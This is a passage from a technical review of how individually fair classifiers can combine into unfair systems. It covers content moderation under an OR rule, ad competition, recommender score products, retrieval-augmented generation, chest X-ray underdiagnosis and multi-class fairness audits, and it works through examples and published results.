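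Theorem 1 covers any two tasks whose distances are not all 0 or 1. For any tie-breaking rule, some pairs of individually fair classifiers become unfair when the two tasks compete for the slot.

The proof is simplest if the household seller always wins ties. Take two people, u and v, who are equally qualified for the job but differ as shoppers. Let the household seller bid on them with probabilities pᵤ and pᵥ. The job advertiser has to treat them alike, so it bids on both with the same probability p′. Its ad appears only if the household seller doesn't bid, so the chances that u and v see it are

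(1 − pᵤ)p′ and (1 − pᵥ)p′.

These differ by p′(pᵥ − pᵤ), which is zero only if p′ is zero or the household seller treats both people the same. For example, with p′ = 0.8, pᵤ = 0.6 and pᵥ = 0.1, u sees the job ad 32% of the time and v sees it 72% of the time. The full proof extends this to other tie-breaking rules, including random ones, by choosing suitable probabilities for each.

Dwork and Ilvento argue that this is common in practice. They cite Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker, who found that an ad meant to be gender-neutral can reach men and women unevenly because other advertisers compete more strongly for some people's attention. Even if the ad reached men and women at equal rates, this competition could still exclude a smaller group, such as mothers.

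A moderation system would have the same structure if it could attach only one label to each post and always chose the most severe. How often the less severe label appeared would then depend on the classifier for the more severe one, even if the less severe label's own classifier had not changed.

### Evidence from image labelling

*Men Also Do Laundry* (Zhao, Andrews and Xiang, 2022) measures how much bias amplification single-label checks miss in computer vision. Bias amplification occurs when a model's predictions link an attribute to a group more strongly than its training data do. For example, if women appear in 60% of the training images labelled "cooking" but in 70% of the images the model labels that way, the amplification is ten percentage points. Earlier measures covered one attribute at a time, although 78.8% of the images in COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, have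 more than one.

A combination of labels can be skewed toward a different group than the individual labels are. In imSitu, a collection of images of people doing things, "unloading" and "indoors" each occur more often with men, but the two together occur more often with women. The men tend to be unloading packages outdoors, and the women laundry or dishes indoors.

Zhao and colleagues therefore scored every combination of attributes that occurred in the data. For a combination m and group g, let b(m, g) be the share of images with m that show g. Their basic measure is

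(1/M) Σ |b_predicted(m, g) − b_training(m, g)|,

where M is the number of combinations. The sum covers only pairs in which the group was over-represented in training. The absolute value prevents increases for some combinations from cancelling decreases for others.

The first test of the new measure used images of handwritten digits, sorted arbitrarily into two groups. Up to three corner pixels in each image were turned white to serve as artificial attributes. Each pixel was white equally often in both groups, but 80% of the images in which the first two were both white belonged to one group. In the models' predictions, that share rose to 92%. All the single-attribute measures gave an amplification of 0.0, while the new measure gave 9.2 points.

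On real images, the researchers repeated training examples until each attribute was about equally common in every group. Including combinations of attributes, rather than measuring only single ones, raised the average absolute amplification from 5.5 to 21.9 points on COCO and from 1.3 to 9.4 on imSitu. But it lowered the figure from 27.4 to 23.1 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that they grouped by hair colour.

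Repairs aimed at single attributes had mixed effects. On COCO, data repair, which trains on a selected subset of the images, moved single-attribute amplification slightly closer to zero, from −0.6 to 0.3, but raised the measure that included combinations from 14.5 to 17.2. On imSitu, however, it reduced that measure from 37.5 to 16.2.

These studies show that models can learn group differences in how labels combine, even after each label is balanced separately. They measure how often labels occur with a group, so they don't give the gap in false positive rates under an OR rule.

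Later work supports this conclusion but casts doubt on the size of the numbers. *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, 2025) points out that the measure gives a combination with very few images as much weight as a common one. When rare combinations were left out on the paper's own version of COCO, the score of a model trained to reduce bias fell from 7.88 to 0.73, so most of its apparent amplification came from sparse data. A model with ordinary training still scored about 8.5.

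They also found that the measure does not separate the model's behaviour from differences between the training and test data. In their hardest test with coloured digits, their bias-reducing model was 74.6% accurate and the ordinary one 25.5%, yet the measure gave the more accurate model the worse score, 26.7 against 14.5.

Another problem is that the absolute value gives the same score to a model that reduces a bias and one that increases it by the same amount. Zhao and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested reporting the signed differences as well. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) ranked nine models on a gender-balanced part of imSitu by how strongly gender influenced their predictions. A second version of Zhao and colleagues' measure, which separates the influence of gender on attributes from the influence of attributes on gender, gave its worst score to the least biased model.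 The single-attribute measures that Tokas and colleagues tested gave all nine models a score of zero.

Tokas and colleagues' own measure reproduced the ranking exactly. It compares how well a separate program can predict the model's output from a person's gender with how well it can predict the true labels from gender. But it combines all attributes and groups into one net figure, so opposite changes can cancel out.

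*Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough* (Hirota, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) proposes a remedy for the problem described in *Men Also Do Laundry*. It uses an image generator to replace the person in each training photo with a synthetic man or woman and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. This balances all combinations of objects at once, including objects that nobody has labelled.

They then measured how much better a program could guess a person's gender from the full set of objects a model predicted than from the true objects. For one standard network on COCO, this measure of bias was 13.4 with the original data, and average precision, a measure of labelling quality, was 66.4. Balancing objects one at a time reduced the bias to 9.7 but also lowered average precision to 62.6. The synthetic images reduced the bias more, to 7.5, and left average precision almost unchanged at 66.0.

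Increasing model size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that link images and text. Model size correlated with performance on ordinary image recognition (0.68) and on a test with one biased attribute (0.48), but barely with performance on a test with several biased attributes at once (0.05). The study used only one benchmark for each kind of bias, so the exact figures may not generalise. The size and quality of the training data were more consistently related to performance on both bias tests.

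## When repairing each component is enough

Repairing each classifier separately can give the groups equal false positive rates on harmless comments for that classifier. Under the OR rule, this is enough to equalize the combined decision's false positive rates when the classifiers' errors also overlap to the same extent in both groups.

### Independent errors

The simplest sufficient condition is that the classifiers' errors are independent within each group. Among the harmless comments about a group, knowing that one classifier misfired on a comment then tells us nothing about whether another did. If pₜ is the rate at which classifier t flags these comments,

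P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a, Y = 0) = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − pₜ).

The right-hand side depends only on the per-label rates, so two groups with equal rates on every label also have equal overall rates. If the per-label rates differ, the overall gap is at most the sum of the per-label gaps. For example, three classifiers with gaps of 0.5 percentage points each produce an overall gap of at most 1.5 percentage points.

Repairing each of two classifiers is enough if their errors have the same correlation in both groups, even if the errors aren't fully independent. It is also enough if the errors never coincide, which Atwood and colleagues assume in a lemma about their training method.

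Independence within a group is a stronger condition than independence for each comment, though the two are easy to confuse. Two classifiers can decide independently about any given comment and still not be independent within the group if some comments are more likely to attract flags than others.

| Chance that each classifier flags a harmless comment | Average rate of each classifier | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
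| Group A: 10% and 10% for every comment | 10% | 19% |
| Group B: 20% and 20% for half, 0% and 0% for the rest | 10% | 18% |
| Group C: 20% and 0% for half, 0% and 20% for the rest | 10% | 20% |

The share of comments that both classifiers flag is p₁p₂ plus the covariance of their flagging probabilities across the group's comments. The covariance is positive in group B, where both classifiers tend to wrongly flag the same kind of comment, and negative in group C, where they wrongly flag different kinds. The differences here are small, but the same effect produced a gap of more than six points in Dwork and Ilvento's college example.

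Training each component on its own data doesn't remove this problem. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies models that all answer the same question. If a single model is wrong about input x with probability qₓ, then t models trained on separate random samples are all wrong about it with probability qₓᵗ. The models' errors are independent for each input, but qₓ can still vary more within one group than within another.

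Shared training data can make matters worse for rare subgroups. If the data contain nobody from a subgroup, every model trained on that data may fail on the subgroup while remaining accurate overall. For a subgroup that makes up 0.1% of the population, the chance that the data contain none of its members is about 37% with 1,000 training examples and 0.7% with 5,000.

In practice, errors often overlap heavily. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies.

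In a hiring simulation, 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, while unrelated rankings would have excluded only 0.3%. Some of this agreement is probably justified, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere. The study didn't compare demographic groups, so it doesn't show that these shared rejections affect some groups more than others.

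### High acceptance rates

Dwork and Ilvento proved a positive result for individual fairness alongside their negative theorems. Suppose a set of colleges satisfies OR fairness and gives every student at least a one-half chance of being admitted somewhere. Their Lemma 3 shows that the set still satisfies OR fairness after adding an individually fair college that also admits every student with probability at least one half.

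The reason is easiest to see from the chances of refusal. Let rᵤ be the chance that all the existing colleges refuse student u, and sᵤ the chance that the new one does. Student u ends up without a place with probability rᵤsᵤ, and for two students u and v

rᵤsᵤ − rᵥsᵥ = rᵤ(sᵤ − sᵥ) + sᵥ(rᵤ − rᵥ).

Each bracket is at most D(u, v) in size, and each multiplier is at most one half, so the whole difference is at most D(u, v).

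Colleges with lower admission chances can sometimes meet the condition when they are grouped into bundles. If every student has at least a 0.3 chance at each college, every student has at least a 0.51 chance of getting into at least one of any two. But each bundle has to be fair as a whole, and it may not be even if each college in it is fair. If two students have chances of 0.3 and 0.5 at each college, the gap between their chances of getting in somewhere is 0.2 after one application and 0.24 after two (0.51 and 0.75).

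The one-half condition doesn't carry over to the AND rule. If one student has a 0.9 chance of meeting each of two independent requirements and another has a 0.5 chance, their chances of meeting both are 0.81 and 0.25, so the difference grows from 0.4 to 0.56. The lemma is also of little use in moderation, where it would require every harmless comment to have at least a 50% chance of being flagged.

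### Running one classifier at random

Dwork and Ilvento offer a procedure called RandomizeThenClassify for tasks that compete for a single slot. The platform fixes a probability for each task, the same for everyone. For each person, it draws one task at random using these probabilities and runs only that task's classifier. If the classifier's answer is positive, the person gets that outcome. Otherwise, the slot stays empty.

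A person's probability of getting task T is the probability of drawing T times the probability that T's classifier accepts them. The first factor is the same for everyone, so it can only shrink the difference between two people. So if every classifier is individually fair, the whole system is too. The advertisers don't have to coordinate or retrain anything, and each classifier's ranking of people stays the same.

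The drawback is fewer positive decisions. In the previous section's example, two equally qualified people saw the job ad 32% and 72% of the time. If the platform tosses a fair coin to choose the advertiser, both see the job ad 40% of the time, which is half the rate at which the job advertiser bids on them. But the slot is then empty 30% of the time for the first person and 55% for the second, up from 8% and 18%.

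A forum could use the same method to remove overlap, since a comment that only one classifier examines can't get two flags. But with three equally likely classifiers, a comment that is toxic but neither insulting nor an identity attack would go to the toxicity classifier only a third of the time. Most forums would probably find that unacceptable.

### Majority votes

Guarantees also exist when several classifiers for the same label are combined by majority vote. In *OxEnsemble*, Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025) designed such a system for medical images, where missing a disease can be fatal. They train every classifier to reach a minimum true positive rate in every group. The majority vote then reaches that minimum too if, roughly speaking, the classifiers are confidently right more often than confidently wrong about the positive cases in each group. If the classifiers' errors are independent,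 a true positive rate above 50% for each classifier is enough.

Equal rates are harder to preserve, because voting can help one group more than another. Suppose three independent members each detect 70% of cases in one group and 75% in the other. Their majority vote detects 78.4% in the first group and 84.4% in the second, so the gap grows from 5 to 6 percentage points even though detection improves in both. Rystrøm and colleagues prove only loose limits on this gap, but consider it less worrying because no group falls below the minimum.

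Auditing the members separately can also lead to the wrong repair. In *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning*, Gohar, Biswas and Rajan (2022) examined a credit model that averaged the predictions of nine classifiers. Removing two classifiers that were fair by themselves reduced the gap in favourable predictions between men and women from 20.3 to 14.8 points.

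### Recommenders that multiply scores

Wang and colleagues ask when repairing each component separately is enough in recommender systems, where the output is a ranking. They begin with a counterexample in which four books are ranked by click score times rating score.

| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click score | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
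| Rating score | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Suppose the top two places get equal exposure and the bottom two get less. Ranking by clicks alone or by ratings alone puts one book from each group in the top two, but ranking by the product of the two scores puts both white authors' books there. Every book's two scores add up to 0.5, so the product is larger for books whose scores are closer together, as the white authors' are.

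Their Theorem 1 shows that fair components combine fairly if each component's log-scores, and their sums across components, are symmetrically distributed within each group. The theorem assumes that exposure differs only between the top and bottom halves of the ranking. With groups of equal size, a component is then fair if both groups have the same median, because half of each group lies above it.

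The proof uses the fact that a symmetric distribution has the same median and mean. The mean of a sum is always the sum of the means, however the components are correlated, but this doesn't generally hold for medians. Under symmetry, the median of the sum is therefore the sum of the medians, which is the same for both groups. The theorem doesn't apply to the four books because their medians match on the original scale but not on the log scale. On the log scale, the midpoint of the click scores corresponds to 0.2 for the non-white authors and about 0.245 for the white authors.

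### Testing a repair before making it

Retraining a component takes a lot of resources, so Wang and colleagues propose a counterfactual test that simulates the repair on existing scores. The analyst sorts the items in each group by their score on one component, then gives each item in group B the score of the item with the same rank in group A, a step called distribution matching. If the third-highest item in group A scored 0.4, the third-highest in group B now scores 0.4 too. The analyst multiplies the new scores by the other components' unchanged scores, ranks everything again and measures the gap.

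Repeating this for each component shows which repair would help most, and repairing all of them at once shows how much separate repairs can achieve. Repairing only one component can increase bias. For example, if one component doubles group A's scores and another halves them, the two errors cancel in the product, and repairing only one of them makes the product biased.

Distribution matching keeps the order of items within each group. Once every component has been matched, the groups can therefore differ only in how the components' scores relate to one another, which is the ranking version of the overlap problem.

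The test on synthetic data shows how much that can matter. Both components favoured group A. In one dataset their scores were independent, and in the other they were anti-correlated in group B, so group B items that scored high on one component tended to score low on the other. An item at rank r received exposure r^(−0.65), which is 1 at the top and about 0.22 in tenth place. The gap is the difference between the two groups' total exposures, divided by the sum of those totals.

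| Components repaired | Gap, independent scores | Gap, anti-correlated in group B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.540 |
| First only | 0.487 | 0.521 |
| Second only | 0.371 | 0.464 |
| Both | −0.037 | 0.252 |

Repairing both components almost removed the gap when the scores were independent, but left nearly half of it when they were anti-correlated. Unequal spread seems a better explanation for the remaining gap than the loss of symmetry Wang and colleagues suggest, because the combined log-scores should still be roughly symmetric in both groups. In group B, a high score on one component tends to cancel a low score on the other, so the products cluster around the middle. Group A then takes most of the very top places, which count most towards exposure. Theorem 1 doesn't capture this because it distinguishes only between the top and bottom halves.

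They also tried a simpler repair that subtracts each group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. On the anti-correlated data, normalising the second component alone reduced the gap to 0.153, but normalising both left it at 0.390. One likely reason is that normalised scores can be negative, so multiplying two very low scores gives a high one.

Distribution matching did better on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 people. Wang and colleagues made up a ranking that multiplied credit amount, age, number of existing credits and number of dependants. Before any repair, the exposure gap between men and women was 0.216. Repairing any single attribute left it between 0.170 and 0.197, repairing credit amount and age together reduced it to 0.130, and repairing all four reduced it to 0.071. Most of the scores were roughly normally distributed, and so symmetric, which fits Theorem 1. But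 nobody would score credit risk by multiplying these attributes, so the result is weak evidence about real lending.

### A production recommender

The strongest evidence comes from a large commercial recommender system that multiplied a click prediction by two predictions of user satisfaction. Wang and colleagues measured its pairwise accuracy. They took pairs of items, one from each group, where the user had clicked only one item, and counted how often the system ranked the clicked item higher. It did so in 58.6% of pairs where the clicked item came from group A and 74.1% of pairs where it came from group B, a gap of 15.5 points.

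In simulated repairs using three versions of distribution matching, repairing one component left a gap of 7.4 to 12.6 points, depending on the component and the version. Repairing all three left a gap of 2.2 to 2.4 points.

Matching the overall score distributions raised accuracy for group A to 67.8% but lowered it for group B to 65.5%. Matching the score differences between clicked and unclicked items raised group A's accuracy to 76.3% and left group B's at 74.1%. But the second method uses the recorded clicks to change the scores, so a retrained model might not achieve the same improvement.

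Wang and colleagues then retrained the components, penalizing each one during training for differences between the groups. Retraining a single component left gaps of 6.7 to 8.8 points, while retraining all three separately reduced the gap to 1.3 points. The data had changed slightly since the simulation, so these figures aren't exactly comparable with the simulated ones, but the pattern is the same. They give no accuracy figures for the retrained system, so it's unclear whether the repair made it less accurate.

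They attribute the success to most of the components being correlated with each other. If two components always rank items in the same order, their product does too, and it has the same accuracy gap.

### When only one component can change

Sometimes a developer controls only one part of a system. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, studied question-answering systems in which an embedder, a small model that matches questions to documents, finds a document for a language model to read. They trained embedders with different degrees of bias and found that the bias of the whole system was roughly

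system bias = s × embedder bias + language model bias,

where s measures how strongly the retrieved document affects the answer. If the language model has a bias of −0.4 towards men and s is 0.8, a neutral embedder leaves the system at −0.4. The embedder needs a bias of +0.5 towards women to bring it to zero. In most of their tests, the embedder that made the system neutral was biased in the opposite direction in this way. Making one component fair is therefore the wrong target if the others stay biased.

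Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used the system's final answers to decide how to retrain one component. Their questions had two correct answers, a man and a woman, and they measured how often the system named only one. On eight of nine topics, retrieval was more likely to find the woman's article, yet the system favoured the man on four. They retrained only the reranker, which selects the documents the language model reads. For each topic, they trained it to favour documents that led the model to name the disadvantaged gender. This cut the average disparity by 51% on one dataset and 40% on another without reducing accuracy.

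### How far this answers the negative theorems

Dwork and Ilvento prove that fair components can combine unfairly, but not how often this happens in practice. Wang and colleagues found that repairing each component separately removed most of the gap between groups in one real system, though they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed elsewhere. They also measure fairness between groups, whereas Dwork and Ilvento's theorems concern individuals.

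The production system was probably a favourable case. Each individual repair narrowed the gap, which suggests that all three components were biased in the same direction. In the lending example from Gradwohl and colleagues, separate repairs created a gap because differences in overlap had been offsetting the lenders' biases.

Multiplied scores also behave differently from an OR over yes-or-no predictions. The closest evidence for the OR rule comes from Atwood and colleagues' experiments on Civil Comments. They found that repairing the component classifiers gave better performance at a given level of fairness than training one classifier on the merged label.

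A forum can run a version of the counterfactual test on its own logged scores for comments that are harmless on every label. It would set each classifier's threshold separately for each group, so that the classifier's false positive rate is the same across groups, and then apply the OR rule again. Any remaining gap between groups comes from differences in how much the classifiers' false positives overlap, so equalising the per-label rates can't close it.

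## What a single overall figure hides

An audit of the overall decision catches every gap that overlapping errors cause, because it counts hidden comments directly. It can still miss large differences between groups if one classifier is harsher on the first group and another is harsher on the second.

### Disparities that cancel

Suppose the forum has two classifiers, for toxicity and identity attacks, and they never flag the same harmless comment.

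| Of 1,000 harmless comments | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as toxic | 80 (8%) | 20 (2%) |
| Flagged as an identity attack | 20 (2%) | 80 (8%) |
| Hidden | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Average per-label rate | 5% | 5% |

The overall decision satisfies equal opportunity exactly. But the toxicity classifier wrongly flags comments about group A four times as often as comments about group B, and the identity-attack classifier does the reverse. Averaging each group's rates across the two labels also hides these differences, because both averages are 5%. Averaging the absolute gaps for the two labels instead gives 6 percentage points.

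Let dₜ be group A's false positive rate on label t minus group B's, counting only harmless comments. The formula for surplus flags then gives

overall gap = Σₜ dₜ − (A's surplus flags per comment − B's surplus flags per comment).

The gaps enter with their signs, so +6 and −6 add up to zero.

The overall rate limits how much the gaps on individual labels can cancel out, because no single classifier can flag a larger share of harmless comments than the forum hides overall. If the forum hides 10% of harmless comments in both groups, the gap between groups on one label can be as large as 10 percentage points, but if it hides 1%, the gap can be at most one point.

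No such limit applies to harmful comments. Suppose the forum correctly hides 100 insulting comments about each group, none of them identity attacks, but labels 40 of those about group A and 5 of those about group B as identity attacks. The overall decisions contain no errors, but the false positive rates for identity attacks on these comments are 40% for group A and 5% for group B.

### When the labels have consequences of their own

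These differences matter most when labels carry different penalties. Suppose the forum suspends authors for one day for a comment labeled toxic and thirty days for one labeled an identity attack. With the rates in the table, it would suspend authors for an average of 0.68 days (0.08 × 1 + 0.02 × 30) per harmless comment about group A and 2.42 days per harmless comment about group B.

Labels also matter when people see them. Telling someone they made an identity attack is more serious than calling their comment toxic, and the two labels may lead to different appeal procedures. Grazioso and colleagues cite a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an explanation of an automated decision must cover the procedure and principles actually applied, in enough detail for the person to contest the decision. If a system decides by combining labels, a useful explanation would probably have to include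 them. The ruling is more relevant to a refused loan than to a hidden comment, because the EU's rules on automated decisions focus on those with legal or similarly significant effects.

Other systems may reuse the labels under a different rule. A Bluesky user who hides only identity attacks would lose 2% of the harmless posts about group A and 8% of those about group B. Even within one forum, parity that depends on errors cancelling out is easily lost. If developers improved the identity-attack classifier until it wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless comments in each group, the overall rates would become 9% for group A and 3% for group B. Both groups would have fewer harmless comments flagged, but a six-point gap would appear between them.

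One reply is that only the final outcome affects people. The commenter in Atwood and colleagues' example cares whether the comment stays up, and if every flag leads to the same silent removal, the 8% and 2% rates make no difference to anyone. This argument is a good one when a forum shows nobody the labels and uses them only to decide on removal. Forcing the per-label rates to match could also widen the overall gap, as in the lending example from Gradwohl and colleagues.

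Grazioso and colleagues object that merging outcomes is never neutral, because it determines which differences count as a disadvantage. The disagreement is therefore largely a factual one about whether each system's labels have any effect apart from the combined decision.

### "No finding" on chest X-rays

Chest X-ray models are a real example of one label summarising many. Public X-ray collections have labels for conditions such as lung lesions and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They also have a "no finding" label, which is true only if no disease label is positive. It equals 1 − maxₜ yₜ over the diseases, which is the negation of the OR rule.

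In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used the "no finding" label to study which ill patients the models of the time classified as healthy. They trained a standard image network on each of three US collections and on all three together, 707,626 images in total. The network learned "no finding" as a separate output, so it was trained directly on the overall label.

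A false positive for "no finding" is an ill patient whom the model calls healthy, so the false positive rate for this label is the underdiagnosis rate. Ill patients are the ones who should receive the favourable outcome, which here is a doctor's attention, so comparing underdiagnosis rates between groups tests equal opportunity.

On MIMIC-CXR, the largest collection, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. In these groups, the model also tended to make the opposite error, labelling healthy patients as ill, less often. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues conclude that the model was biased towards labelling these patients healthy, since random noise would have raised both error rates.

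One collection, from the US National Institutes of Health, showed a different pattern, with the highest rates among men and among patients over 80. Small samples may explain part of this. But the meaning of an overall label also depends on its component labels, and that collection shares only seven disease labels with the others, so "no finding" rules out a different set of diseases there.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defend their focus on the final outcome by arguing that a patient with the wrong diagnosis still sees a doctor, who can correct it, while a patient the model labels healthy may wait longer for care. This argument is persuasive for triage, where the model is mainly used to decide who gets seen first.

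A single underdiagnosis rate leaves out which diseases the model misses. The underdiagnosed patients were more likely than ill patients in general to have a lung lesion and less likely to have pleural effusion. A difference in overall rates could therefore come partly from the mix of diseases in each group. For example, suppose a model misses 40% of lesions and 10% of effusions in both groups, and each ill patient has one of the two. If half of the ill patients in one group have lesions, its underdiagnosis rate is 25%. If only a fifth do in the other group, its rate is 16%. The fix would be to detect lesions better in everyone, whereas a model that misses lesions more often in one group would need a different fix.

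The results also depend on which rate is used. When the researchers instead measured the share of patients called healthy who were really ill, the results favoured women over men and younger patients over older ones. They attribute this to differences in how common illness is between the groups. Few patients under 20 are ill, so a "healthy" verdict for that age group is usually right, even if the model misses many of those who are ill.

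These results describe models from 2021, and software extracted the labels from medical reports, which may reflect biased diagnoses. But newer models have shown similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model that links images and text, again using "no finding" on MIMIC. Underdiagnosis rates differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and groups with more of one kind of error again had less of the other.

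### How much merging classes can hide

The closest recent measurements of what merging outcomes hides come from Grazioso and colleagues, who compared one-against-the-rest checks with full multi-class measures. They studied multi-class prediction, so their results don't cover labels that occur together.

The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the student data and on 48,842 US census records. Two of the three census classes split people with incomes up to $50,000 by education, and the third contains everyone with a higher income.

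For each model they computed five gaps between groups. Besides demographic parity and equalized odds, they used

- conditional demographic parity, which compares only people who share a relevant characteristic, such as having moved away from home to study
- predictive parity, which requires a given prediction to be right equally often in every group
- equal accuracy, which requires the same share of correct predictions in every group.

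They computed the same gaps for each class against the rest, merging the classes either before or after training. The table gives some of the gaps between male and female students for the original predictions.

| Measure | Dropout against the rest | Enrolled against the rest | Graduate against the rest | All three classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Equalized odds | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
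| Predictive parity | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Equal accuracy | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

A university that checked only dropout predictions would find a predictive parity gap of 0.05, about a third of the full figure. The distortions grew when the researchers also split students by whether they came from abroad. The full predictive parity gap was then 0.63, compared with 0.38 for dropout against the rest and 0.23 for a new model trained only to predict dropout. The last understated the full figure by 0.40. But merging classes before training overstated one accuracy gap by 0.16. Adding synthetic examples of rare groups to the training data didn't solve the problem, and the largest understatement in those runs was 0.44.

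The largest distortions are the least reliable. International men made up only 0.68% of the students, so some of their rates are probably based on very few people. The figures of 0.40 and 0.16 also compare two different models, so they don't isolate the effect of merging on measurement. The gaps between men and women are smaller but more reliable.

One result from the census data looks like an example of cancellation. The model's accuracy over all three classes differed by 3.7 percentage points between men and women, but the difference rose to 12.5 points when the researchers merged the two low-income classes. Grazioso and colleagues count the larger figure as an overestimate, but the three-class figure seems to hide part of the disparity.

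Each misclassified person counts as an error in exactly two of the three one-against-the-rest checks, the one for their true class and the one for their predicted class. The full accuracy gap is therefore half the sum of the three separate gaps, with their signs. If the other two gaps, of 1.6 and 3.8 points, both ran in the opposite direction to the 12.5-point gap, the full gap would be (12.5 − 1.6 − 3.8)/2, or about 3.6 points, close to the reported 3.7. Any other combination of signs would give at least 5.15 points. The model thus seems to have made more errors about high incomes for one sex and more errors between the two low-income classes for the other.

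### Comparing the whole distribution of errors

Grazioso and colleagues describe a hospital triage system that is right 85% of the time for every group, but its errors for one group are all routine patients marked as urgent, while its errors for another are all emergencies marked as routine. Checking accuracy for each true class would reveal this difference, but it can miss others. For example, a system could recognise 80% of emergencies in both groups but mark the rest as urgent in one group and as routine in the other.

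Dentcheva and Tian proposed in August 2026 to compare each group's whole distribution of predictions. Their definition of fairness requires

P(Ŷ = k | Y = c, G = s) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = c)

for every predicted class k, true class c and group s. This is the multi-class form of equalized odds. They add a standard statistical test, Pearson's chi-square test, to judge whether the differences in a sample are larger than chance would produce. For each true class, the auditor makes a table of predictions by group and computes

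χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E,

where O is the observed count in a cell and E is the count expected if all groups had the same distribution.

The test also works for label sets if we treat each set as a class. In the cancellation example, the forum leaves up 900 harmless comments in each group. It flags 80 comments in group A and 20 in group B as toxic only, and 20 in group A and 80 in group B as identity attacks only. The expected counts for the flagged comments are all 50, so χ² = 4 × 30²/50 = 72. With three outcomes and two groups, any value above about 6 is significant at the 5% level. The same test on the overall decision gives zero, because the forum hides 100 comments in each group.

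The test needs enough data. With 100 harmless comments per group and the same percentages, χ² falls to 7.2, which is still significant for a single test. But Dentcheva and Tian divide the significance level by the number of true classes to avoid false alarms. Two labels combine into four true classes, which raises the threshold to about 8.8, so the forum would pass. A pass may therefore only mean that the sample was small. In a very large sample, even a trivial difference can cause a failure.

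Dentcheva and Tian also propose a training method based on coherent risk measures. These come from finance and express an uncertain loss as one number, usually with extra weight on bad outcomes. For one true class and two groups with shares π₁ and π₂ and risks ρ₁ and ρ₂, the method computes

ρ = π₁ρ₁ + π₂ρ₂ + κπ₁π₂|ρ₁ − ρ₂|,

where κ is between 0 and 1. With two equally large groups and κ = 1, risks of 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.35, while equal risks of 0.3 give 0.30. Training therefore favours the equal outcome although the average is the same. The method combines the classes in a similar way, so that a classifier can't neglect one class to do well on another.

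This training method is less strict than the definition of fairness. It computes one risk per true class for each group. The loss doesn't depend on which wrong class the model favoured, so two groups could have equal risks but receive different kinds of errors.

The experiments don't settle whether this matters, because they cover only yes-or-no tasks. In those tasks, the true positive rate fully determines the distribution of predictions among truly positive cases. Dentcheva and Tian predicted high incomes from census data and compared three racial groups over 100 runs. The chi-square test rejected equal true positive rates in 54% of runs with an ordinary classifier, 12% with an older fairness method, and 10% with their classifier. Their classifier's F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, was slightly higher than the ordinary one's (0.789 against 0.781).

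### How reliable the separate figures are

An auditor can avoid cancellation by reporting a gap for every label, but those gaps depend heavily on how the auditor measures them. *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (Hall, Chern and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem for models that name the objects in a picture. In its opening example of cancellation, a model might recognise objects equally well overall in pictures of men and of women, yet struggle with neckties when no man is present and just as much with handbags when no woman is present.

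The researchers then tested CLIP, a model that links images and text, on the Visual Genome collection of about 108,000 images. They measured average precision, which is high when the model ranks images that contain an object above those that don't. Under the standard procedure, the average over all objects did not differ significantly between images of men and images of women. The researchers then refined how they assigned images to groups and, in both groups, sampled five images without an object for every image with it. With these changes, CLIP did significantly better on images of men. For some objects, including earrings and helmets, the favoured group switched.

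Precision is the share of positive predictions that are right, and it depends on how common the object is. If α is the share of images that contain it,

precision = α·TPR / (α·TPR + (1 − α)·FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups. If the object appears in 20% of one group's images and 5% of the other's, precision is 80% in the first group and about 46% in the second, even though the model treats both alike. Hall and colleagues therefore recommend comparing true and false positive rates, or fixing the ratio of positive to negative examples. But those rates require a threshold for each label, and the measured gaps for some objects changed when the threshold did.

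Labels can also mean different things in different groups. In Visual Genome, "base" more often means a baseball base in images of men and the bottom of an object in images of women. In Dollar Street, a collection of household photos from around the world, about 30% of the pictures of showers from Asia show a bucket or basin, compared with less than 5% of those from Europe. A gap for "shower" may therefore partly reflect two different objects with the same label. *Towards Reliable Fairness Assessments of Multi-Label Image Classifiers*, a workshop version from December 2024, again concludes that such choices can change which group a model appears to favour.

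Hall and colleagues use per-label gaps to find errors worth inspecting by hand, and warn that these gaps are not enough to certify a model as fair. They balanced how often each object appeared but not how often objects appeared together, which they think probably can't be controlled exactly. If suits and ties appear together more often in pictures of men, for instance, a gap for "tie" may partly reflect how well the model recognises suits.

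## Training components for a fair overall decision

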